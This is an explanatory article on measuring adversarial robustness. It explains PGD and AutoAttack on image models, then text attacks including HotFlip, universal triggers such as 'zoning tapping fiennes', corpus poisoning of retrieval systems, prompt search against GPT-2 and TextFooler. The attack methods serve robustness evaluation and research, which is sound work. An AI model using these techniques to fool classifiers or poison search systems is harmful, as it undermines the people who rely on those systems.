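# Why text models have lacked a standard gradient attack for measuring robustness

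## How image models are tested, and what is different about text

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model err, even though the correct answer has not changed. In the best-known cases, the input is an image. For example, well-chosen changes to every pixel in a photograph of a cat, each too small to see, can make an image classifier that recognised the cat output a different label. A model's robustness is its ability to withstand such alterations. Researchers measure it by using an automatic search to alter each input in a test set within an agreed limit, then counting how many the model still answers correctly.

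For images, the usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD) or a refinement of it. Text models have had no equally standard attack, though researchers have proposed candidates since 2018. Gradient attacks work on images, so looking at images first makes it easier to see what each candidate for text had to work around.

Such a test produces two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Evaluators usually attack only the inputs that the model already classifies correctly, so either number can be calculated from the other and the model's accuracy on untouched inputs. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% on untouched inputs to 45% under attack, the attack success rate is 50%.

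### Following the gradient

The search uses the same loss that the model was trained to reduce. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and its loss is a number that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each number in the image, the rate at which the loss would change if that number increased slightly. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Attacks that use this gradient are called first-order attacks. They are also white-box attacks, because computing the gradient requires access to the weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to find changes that work by trial and error.

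Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attack the form that stuck. They describe the attacker's power as a set $S$ of allowed changes. For images, $S$ usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The attacker wants the change in $S$ that makes the loss as large as possible, and looks for it in steps:

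$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, so every pixel value moves by the same step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves the result to the nearest point in the allowed set around the original image $x$. With a limit per pixel, this takes very little computation because any value past its limit is just set to the limit.

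For example, suppose a two-pixel image has the values (0.50, 0.20), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the model answers "cat" whenever the score $s = 0.52 - 2x_1 + 3x_2$ is above zero. For this image $s = 0.12$, so the model correctly answers "cat". The loss rises as $s$ falls, so its gradient points along (2, −3). The signs are (+1, −1), so each step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. Let the limit on the change to each pixel be $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and the step size be $\alpha = 0.02$. The first step leads to (0.52, 0.18), which is within the limit and has $s = 0.02$, so the model still answers "cat". The second step would lead to (0.54, 0.16), but that changes each pixel by 0.04 from the original, so the projection brings the image back to (0.53, 0.17). Now $s = -0.03$, and the model no longer answers "cat".

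The other three ways of moving both pixels by the full 0.03 all leave the score above zero. With two pixels, an attacker could have tried all four combinations. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and so $2^{3072}$ combinations, which is too many to try, but one gradient computation gives a direction for every value. The slopes are constant in the toy model but change in a neural network, so PGD recomputes them after each step.

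PGD might not work well, because a neural network's loss can have many local maxima and gradient ascent can stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, so a model robust against PGD is robust against all such "first-order" attacks. They allowed that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist, but their restarts had not found any.

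### Why PGD became the yardstick

PGD became a common test because it is strong and because the field settled on a limit for how much an attack may change an image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image models, allows a change of up to 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Earlier researchers had chosen such thresholds so that the correct label should stay the same for every image within the limit. An evaluator can therefore count every changed answer as an error without asking a person to look at the altered picture.

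The limit is known to exclude some images that a person would accept as the same picture. For example, a rotated photo of a cat still shows a cat but lies far outside the limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness within such a limit as a necessary but not sufficient condition that still let researchers compare methods numerically.

PGD also takes little compute and has few settings. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Besides the limit, the user picks a step size, a number of steps and a number of random restarts, all of which have customary values. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of clothing images, used 20 steps of a quarter of the limit each, the same number and size of steps that Mądry and colleagues had used for their hardest test on CIFAR-10 nine years earlier.

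*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all presented with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the defence made gradients useless for finding them, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step that has no derivative. Gradient attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training with PGD, which trains the model on adversarial examples produced by the attack, was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

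One of their repairs matters for text too, where steps without a derivative are unavoidable. Suppose a defence sends the image through a filter $g$ that has no usable derivative but changes the image little, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker runs the filter as normal in the forward pass. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker treats the filter as if it had left the image unchanged, with a derivative of 1. This is called the straight-through estimator. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it is good enough to find adversarial examples.

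### What a weak attack hides

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model is right for every allowed change. No one can compute it for a large network. Croce and colleagues point out that, with the usual limits on changes, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack tries only some of the allowed changes. If one of them fools the model, the model is not robust on that input, but if none does, a better attack might still succeed. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a higher bound.

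Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model that classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under an attack that takes a single large step along the signs of the gradient, to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and to 45.8% under twenty. Testing the model with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

PGD can also be a weak attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace its failures partly to the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model is extremely confident, the slopes of that loss become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and PGD has no slope to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its decisions. The scores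 of one published CIFAR-10 model were already so large that almost every slope vanished, and dividing them by a constant made PGD effective again.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the label. The fourth is a black-box random search, which uses no gradients, so obfuscated gradients don't affect it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences, and separately on some randomised ones. For 48 of the 49, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models and thirty points for eight. One model, with a reported robust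 accuracy of 31.4%, kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under the version with the other loss.

Such cases are common. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Athalye and colleagues list several early signs of a failing gradient attack: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient found none, or the success rate stays below 100% even with no limit on the change to the image. Each of these is impossible, or nearly so, when the gradient attack works properly.

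AutoAttack has since replaced plain PGD as the reference test for image models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, all with AutoAttack scores. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. In Croce and Hein's earlier evaluation, the model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under AutoAttack with the same limit of 8/255. Because both models faced the same test, the difference between their scores can be read as progress.

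Plain PGD still overestimates robustness somewhat, but an error of a few points is tolerable in a test that takes little compute. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for a set of ImageNet models under both AutoAttack and 100 steps of PGD. One model's accuracy is 55.1% under PGD and 50.1% under AutoAttack, and another's is 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

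Croce and colleagues achieve this reliability in RobustBench partly by excluding models whose gradients with respect to the input are zero, models with random components, and models that run their own optimisation before producing an output, because no standard attack works on all of these. Text classifiers have something close to the first property because the step from words to numbers has no derivative.

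### When the limit counts pixels

Some of the difficulty with text also arises with images when the attacker is limited in how many pixels may change, rather than how far each pixel may change. For example, the attacker may be allowed to set 20 pixels to any colour. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the usual first-order tools then have "no direct counterpart". The attacker has to choose which pixels to change as well as their new colours, and changing a pixel from dark to bright is a large step, so the gradient at the starting point may poorly predict the final loss.

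For nine CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the effect the gradient predicted for changing one more pixel and the actual effect was between 0.10 and 0.28. For ImageNet models it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predicted sizes were useless. The gradient still helped suggest which pixels to try, so the attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses it to propose changes but keeps a change only if the true loss, recomputed, has improved. A variant that accepted every proposal failed on between 9.1 and 29.2 percentage points more of the images.

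Editing a sentence is a change of this sort. The attacker alters a few positions, and alters each of them completely.

### What a text model receives

Before a text model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of entries long. The numbers are only labels, so tokens 4,000 and 4,001 are not necessarily similar, and there is no token 4,000.5 between them.

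For calculation, one can write a token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a large table of learned numbers picks out one row, the token's embedding, which is the vector that represents the token inside the model. The later steps are all differentiable, as in an image model, so an attacker can easily compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding or the one-hot vector.

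The difficulty comes when the attacker takes a step. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that "good" sat at (1.0, 0.2), "great" at (1.3, 0.4) and "dull" at (−0.8, 0.1). A small PGD step from "good" might lead to (0.95, 0.15), which is not the embedding of any word. Projection onto the nearest token gives "good" again, and the attack can repeat this indefinitely without changing the word. To reach another word, a step has to cover at least half the distance to "great", about 0.18, and it has to go much further to reach "dull". Over such distances the slope at the starting point is no longer reliable, as with the pixels above.

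One workaround is a continuous relaxation. The attacker lets the one-hot vector hold weights between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for "good" and 0.3 for "dull", follows the gradient in those weights, and converts the result into real tokens at the end. But nobody can type a blend of two words, and the blend may fool the model when neither word does.

Rando and colleagues likewise write that gradient methods are less effective on large language models partly because the input is discrete. On images, they write, automated attacks reliably found the worst case and did so better than people.

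Work on text attacks often involves two kinds of language model, as targets or as tools. A causal language model, such as a chat model, predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked language model, such as BERT, is trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, which makes it useful for suggesting replacement words. Given "the plot was ___ but the acting was fine", it returns a ranked list of words that fit. Developers build text classifiers on both kinds of model.

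### Too many sentences to try

Gradients are awkward to use on text, but trying every possible change instead would take far too long. If an attacker may change five words in a 20-word sentence, with 50 candidate replacements for each word, there are 15,504 ways to choose the five positions and $50^5 = 312{,}500{,}000$ ways to fill them. The product is about 4.8 trillion sentences. At a thousand sentences a second, a full search for a single test input would take more than 150 years.

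A greedy search needs far fewer trials. It tries all 1,000 single replacements, keeps the best, then tries the 950 that remain at the other positions, and so on, for a total of 4,500 trials over five rounds. But it can miss combinations of words that work only together. Many attacks reduce the number of trials further by choosing which positions to edit before looking for replacements, but this can lead them to choose the wrong positions. For example, deleting "plot" from a review might raise the loss by 0.3, while deleting "slow" raises it by 0.1. An attacker who ranks positions this way will edit "plot". But if the best replacement for "plot" adds only 0.2, while some replacement for "slow" adds 0.9, it would have been better to edit "slow". The best position and the best replacement depend on each other. This coupling of site and content doesn't arise for PGD on images, because under the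 usual limit every pixel may change.

### Keeping the text natural

Text also has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit. Text attacks usually have a budget, such as a maximum share of words that may change, but a budget does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Turning "the film was good" into "the film was bad" changes one word, and a classifier that then switches from positive to negative has made no error. A budget also does not keep the sentence readable. An attack that can insert any token tends to produce strings that no person would write, and a model's failure on those reveals little about how it handles real text.

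Researchers therefore ask for fluency, meaning that the altered text should still read naturally. Since asking people about every candidate is impractical, they mostly use perplexity as a stand-in. It measures how unexpected a text is to a causal language model. If the model gives the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the probabilities $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$, each in view of the tokens before it, then

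$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If an attacker replaces the last token with an odd one of probability 1/1024, the product falls to 1/65,536 and the perplexity rises to 16.

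One strange word has quadrupled the perplexity of a four-token text. In a 100-token text, the same replacement would raise it by less than 6% if the other probabilities stayed the same. They often change, because every later token now follows an odd word and may become less likely too. Perplexity therefore depends on the whole text, so an attacker cannot keep it low by setting a separate limit for each token, the way PGD clips each pixel.

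An equivalent of PGD for text would have to overcome three obstacles, which *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes in similar terms. First, tokens are discrete, so a small step along the gradient does not lead to another text. Second, the best position to edit and the best replacement depend on each other, so the attack has to choose them together. Third, the edited text should stay fluent, but fluency depends on the whole sentence, and no one has a projection for it as simple as clipping a pixel.

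## HotFlip: estimating the effect of a token swap from the gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient on text without taking small steps. It predicts how every possible swap of one token for another would change the loss, then makes the swap with the largest predicted increase. Many later text attacks rely on the same estimate, so its errors affect them too.

### Scoring every swap at once

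The gradient with respect to a token's one-hot vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for token $b$ is the rate at which the loss would change if the attacker mixed a little of $b$ into that position. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ means lowering the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and raising the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1. If the slopes stayed the same all the way, the loss would change by

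$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a} = (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_e L$$

Here $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the one-hot vector's entries for the two tokens, $e_a$ and $e_b$ are their embeddings, and $\nabla_e L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimate is therefore the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the new and old embeddings.

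In the previous section's example, the embeddings were (1.0, 0.2) for "good", (1.3, 0.4) for "great" and (−0.8, 0.1) for "dull". Suppose a classifier correctly labels a review containing "good" as positive, and the gradient of the loss at that word is (−0.5, 0.2). Swapping in "great" changes the embedding by (0.3, 0.2), so the estimated change in loss is −0.15 + 0.04 = −0.11. Swapping in "dull" changes it by (−1.8, −0.1), for an estimate of 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, so HotFlip would choose "dull".

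A 20-token sentence with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 600,000 single swaps, and computing the true loss for each would take about 600,000 forward passes. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them with one forward pass, one backward pass and some fast multiplication. It also ranks the swaps at all positions together, so for a single edit it chooses both the position and the replacement.

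To make several edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partly edited texts and extends each of them every round. The attack recomputes the gradient after each edit and scores a sequence of edits by summing their estimates. With a beam of width $b$ and $r$ edits, the search takes on the order of $br$ forward and backward passes. Computing the true losses instead would take about $L|V|$ times as many forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

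HotFlip can also insert or delete a character by treating the edit as a series of swaps. Inserting a letter pushes each later letter one place to the right, so every position from the insertion to the end of the word gets a new character. The attack adds up the estimates for these swaps and divides by a factor that grows with their number, so that edits aren't favored merely because they involve more swaps.

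### Results on characters and words

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a character-level classifier, in which each token is a single character, that sorted news articles from the AG's News dataset into four topics. The attacker could change at most 10% of an article's characters, and each altered word had to be outside the vocabulary, so that edits would produce misspellings rather than other words. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" was enough to switch the classifier's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

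With a beam width of 10, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required the classifier to have a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong topic. With a required confidence of 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. A greedy search did less well, particularly at high confidence, and a black-box attacker who tried random character changes did much worse. The edits rarely hid the topic from people. Crowd workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the original articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

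The attack was also fast enough for adversarial training. Using only swaps, it succeeded on 98.16% of inputs against the ordinary model and 69.32% against a model trained on examples generated by HotFlip. The rate was 95.63% after training on random character changes and 87.43% after training with small disturbances to the embeddings, which correspond to no real text. The HotFlip-trained model had an advantage because the test attack was also HotFlip, though with a stronger search than the one used in training.

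Word swaps were harder, because changing a word can change the correct answer, which a misspelling rarely does. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (they pointed in nearly the same direction). They also ruled out changing stop-words, such as "the", and swapping one form of a word for another. On a sentiment classifier for film reviews, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly. In one, "terrific" replaced "good" in a sarcastic remark about a film's title, and the classifier labelled the scathing review positive.

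As with any attack, its failure on the other 98% doesn't prove that the classifier was robust there, especially since the constraints ruled out most replacements.

### One trigger for every input

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used the estimate to look for a trigger, a single short sequence of tokens that would cause errors on almost any input. They started with a placeholder such as "the the the", put it in front of each example in a batch and computed the gradient of the loss for the label they wanted the model to give. Averaging this gradient over the batch gave one estimate for each possible swap in the trigger. They then took the swaps with the lowest estimated loss at each position, measured their true loss on the batch and kept the best.

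Adding the three words "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues had barred words that express sentiment from the trigger. A one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%. On a reading-comprehension dataset, another trigger, which contained the words "new york", made one model give that answer to 46.7% of questions beginning with "where". With a different model, it worked on only 9.4% of these questions.

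Wallace and colleagues' most dramatic result is weaker evidence for the gradient's usefulness. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence reduced accuracy on the implied pairs from about 90% to below 1% for three models, including one they had not used in the search. But "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, and picking words by this association, without the gradient, worked almost as well. For example, "tv" reduced one model's accuracy on these pairs to 1.45%, compared with 0.15% for "nobody". Also, "implies" may no longer be the correct answer once the second sentence begins with "nobody".

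Wallace and colleagues also tried PGD in embedding space, projecting onto the nearest token, but the HotFlip estimate converged faster, so they used it for all their experiments. Their results improved greatly when they checked the true loss of more of the top-ranked candidates, which means the first candidate was not reliably the best.

### Why the estimate goes wrong

The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the old token and the new one. In a neural network it usually doesn't. Suppose that embeddings have two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and that near the current token the loss is

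$$L(x, y) = 2x - y - x^2$$

The current token sits at (0, 0), where the loss is 0 and the gradient is (2, −1). The attacker can swap it for either of two others:

| Position of the new token | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +2 | +1 |
| (3, 1) | +5 | −4 |

The first token would have raised the loss, but an attacker who trusts the gradient picks the second, which lowers the loss and makes the model more confident in the correct answer.

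Moving towards the second token raises the loss at first. A quarter of the way there, at (0.75, 0.25), the loss is about 0.69 higher than at the start. On an image, PGD could stop at such a point, recompute the gradient and change direction. In text there is no token at that point, so the attacker has to go all the way to (3, 1) or not make the swap.

With pixels, the attacker can also make the error as small as necessary by taking a shorter step. In this example the error is exactly $x^2$. A step one tenth as long has one tenth of the predicted gain but only one hundredth of the error, so for short enough steps the prediction is almost exact. The attacker can't shorten the distance between two tokens, which is fixed when training ends.

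Ranking tokens by this estimate makes the problem worse. Along any promising direction, the estimate grows in proportion to distance, so the more distant of two tokens ranks higher. The top of the list therefore tends to contain distant tokens, for which the estimate is least reliable.

### How often the gradient finds the best swap

The estimate is also used outside attacks on classifiers. For instance, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain a model's predictions, includes HotFlip. Some of the most direct measurements of the estimate's error come from such neighbouring fields.

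*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) describes an attack on search systems that turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages closest to the query. The attack builds a 30-token passage that the system will return for as many queries as possible. When the researchers ranked replacement tokens by the gradient's estimate, the swap that was actually best came first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,500, the paper's example size, would include the best one about 0.03% of the time. The estimate is therefore very informative, but an attack that always made the top-ranked swap would usually miss the best one.

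Su and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the 150 candidate swaps whose true loss is computed in each round. Their method takes the five highest-ranked tokens at each of the 30 positions. The version of HotFlip common in this field takes the top 150 tokens at one randomly chosen position, and the third method chooses candidates at random. The table shows how often the finished passage appeared in the first 20 results for unseen queries, for three search models tested on questions answered from Wikipedia.

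| Search model | Top 5 at every position | Top 150 at one random position | Random candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 92.5% | 91.08% | 80.24% |
| ANCE | 80.92% | 65.68% | 31.0% |
| DPR-nq | 2.19% | 2.03% | 1.66% |

On ANCE, gradient-based candidates at a random position succeeded more than twice as often as random candidates. On Contriever, random search already worked well and using the gradient added about 11 points, while on DPR-nq nothing worked.

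In another test, Su and colleagues found that their candidate set contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's. Most of that gap probably arises because the version of HotFlip they tested chose a position at random, and a random position out of 30 is seldom the right one. The original HotFlip ranked the swaps at all positions together, so the 13% doesn't measure how accurate its gradient estimate is.

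Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, looked more closely at where the good swaps fall in the gradient's ranking. They searched for short texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each of 50 features, they replayed the most and least successful of several earlier searches. At every step of a replay, they generated 128 candidate swaps and recorded which ones improved on the text at that step. Half of the candidates came from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. The other half came from the language model's predictions of which tokens were likely at that position, without using the gradient. Each replay followed the original search's path regardless of how the candidates scored, so both halves were tested on the same texts.

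Among the gradient's 1,024 candidates, a token ranked near the top was not much more likely to help than one near the bottom. But the improvements near the top were larger, so the highest ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient was thus a poor predictor of whether a swap would help, but somewhat better for finding the few that helped a great deal.

The even spread is weaker evidence against the gradient ranking than it seems, because Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and all 1,024 candidates were already in the top half per cent of the ranking. When Cardoso and colleagues instead drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among tokens that the gradient ranked highly.

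The gradient ranking was wrong in a different way for candidates from the language model's predictions. Many of the candidates that improved the text ranked highly, but others were scattered through the middle of the ranking, and a second cluster was at the very bottom. The tokens at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting, and an attacker who considers only the top of the ranking would never try them.

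A more recent comparison with random swaps is harder to interpret. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a HotFlip-style attack on six small language models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. At randomly chosen positions, the attack computed the true loss for the 50 tokens with the highest estimates and kept the best one if it raised the loss. In all six models, this disrupted the output more than random tokens at the same positions did. But each attack token was the best of 50, while each random token was a single draw, unchecked against the true loss, so some of the difference would remain even if the gradient contained no information. The random candidates of Su and colleagues are a fairer control because that search could also choose among 150.

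### Making the estimate more accurate

Later attacks mostly handle the error by using the ranking to shortlist tokens, then computing the true loss for each one. Some researchers have also tried to reduce the error itself.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to distance and searches only nearby tokens. The method looks for glitch tokens, which a language model fails to repeat when asked to, often because they were rare in its training data. Such tokens tend to leave the model very unsure of what comes next, so the search tries to maximise that uncertainty. From a starting token, it finds the 32 nearest tokens in embedding space, estimates the uncertainty for each from the gradient, and computes the true value for the eight with the highest estimates. The best of the eight becomes the next starting point. In the example with $L(x, y)$, a search limited to tokens within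 a distance of 2 would exclude (3, 1) and correctly choose (1, 0).

Wu and colleagues found fewer glitch tokens when they removed the limit, and generally fewer as they raised the number of neighbours above 32. With the limit in place, the search still worked when they computed the true value for only one token per round. These results fit their explanation, but they might also arise because glitch tokens cluster together in embedding space, an observation that an earlier detection method relies on. If they do cluster, searching near the last one found would help even if the estimate were no more accurate there.

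It is also unclear how well the remedy would carry over to attacks on classifiers. A word's nearest neighbours are often words the model treats similarly, so swapping them in may change the loss very little. HotFlip's word-level attack, which used a cosine threshold to restrict swaps in a similar way, found 41 adversarial examples.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, kept the whole vocabulary and changed the gradient. They put several random tokens in the position being changed, compute the gradient at each, and use the average instead of the gradient at the current token. They reasoned that an average would be less noisy and would describe the loss better over long distances. In the example above, the gradients at the three tokens are (2, −1), (0, −1) and (−4, −1), with an average of about (−0.67, −1). The estimate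 for the token at (1, 0) becomes −0.67 and the one for (3, 1) becomes −3. Both estimates are wrong, and the first has the wrong sign, but they rank the better token first, which is what matters for an attack that then checks the true loss.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce a given three-token output. Among outputs for which at least one search found a prompt, their method succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt, a similar search that uses the gradient at the current token. They could credit the gain to averaging because the output was fixed, so the other new component of their method did not affect the ranking. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), which describes another attack on search systems, averages the gradient over texts with random substitutions and likewise reports that averaging was one of the two most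 important parts of its design.

### No term for fluency

HotFlip ranks swaps only by their estimated effect on the loss, not by how the text reads. Its rule for characters deliberately produces misspellings. Its rules for words do more to preserve the sentence, but they compare each new word with the one it replaces, not with the words around it. One of the 41 examples replaces "exudes" with "infuses" in a remark that an actor "exudes none of the charm" a film needs. Both words are verbs with similar embeddings, but "infuses none of the charm" is unnatural English.

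Without such rules, the search tends to produce strings like "zoning tapping fiennes". Wallace and colleagues left the search for grammatical triggers to future work. Su and colleagues admit that their passages often make no sense, which would make them easy to detect and filter out.

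## TextFooler and its relatives: word substitution without gradients

HotFlip chooses from the whole vocabulary at every position, so it needs a gradient to narrow the choice, and its edits often spoil the sentence. An attacker who accepts only synonyms has far fewer words to try. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten usable synonyms, there are 200 possible single-word swaps, and the attacker can run the classifier on all of them to see which works best. Researchers call each run a query.

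Most later attacks on text classifiers work this way. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) write in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* that many of the white-box text attacks of around 2018 borrowed from image attacks, but the discreteness of text made this awkward, and methods designed for text have since become more common. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) add in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* that gradients are slow to compute for very large models. They also note that people who test a model usually have its weights, so working without them makes more sense for a real attacker than for an evaluator. In their pilot experiments, though, gradients gave no advantage in deciding which words to edit.

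### TextFooler on one sentence

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which later papers on text attacks often use as a baseline. TextFooler needs the classifier's probability for each label, but not the classifier's weights. One of the attacked film reviews reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The classifier correctly labelled it negative. In the walk-through below, the sentence and the final replacements are real, but the probabilities and the order of the edits are invented.

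The attack first ranks the words. It deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label $Y$ falls:

$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i})$$

Here $X$ is the full sentence, $X_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without the word, and $F_Y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label. (If deleting the word changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability.) Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the full sentence, 0.70 without "contrived", 0.80 without "situations" and 0.85 without "totally". The scores are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, so the attack will edit the words in that order, skipping any stop-words.

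Next, it lists synonyms for "contrived" by taking up to 50 of the nearest words in a separate set of word vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It keeps only words with the same part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. It discards candidates that change this vector too much.

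The attack then queries the classifier with every remaining candidate. Suppose that "engineered" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.75 and no other candidate lowers it further. TextFooler keeps "engineered" and moves on to "situations", where "circumstances" lowers the probability to 0.60. Two candidates for "totally" then push it below 0.5, which changes the label. When several candidates succeed, the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, in this case "fully". The review now describes characters in "impossibly engineered circumstances" who are "fully estranged from reality", and the classifier labels it positive.

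TextFooler searches greedily in two phases. It first fixes the order of the word positions, then tries replacements in that order without going back to an earlier word, so it can miss the best edit.

Even so, the attack was very effective by the usual measure. On short film reviews, it cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing an average of 16.7% of the words. On longer reviews from IMDB, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words changed. The ranking contributed a lot to these drops. When Jin and colleagues edited the same share of words in the short reviews but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

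### Candidates from a masked language model

TextFooler uses the same list of synonyms for a word regardless of the surrounding sentence. In one failure, it changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is close to one sense of "show". In 2020, two groups replaced the list with predictions from BERT, which depend on the context.

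*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept the two phases but ranked words by masking them instead of deleting them. To find replacements, it runs BERT once on the whole sentence and takes the 48 most likely words at each position. The sentence stays unmasked in this step because if the attack hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT would have no reason to prefer words related to cats, and "dog" would fit just as well.

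The attack gets its candidates for every position from a single pass of BERT and does not need a second model to score each edited sentence. On IMDB reviews, it averaged 454 queries and 16 seconds per review, compared with 1,134 queries and 42 seconds for TextFooler. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy slightly further, to 11.4% compared with 13.6%.

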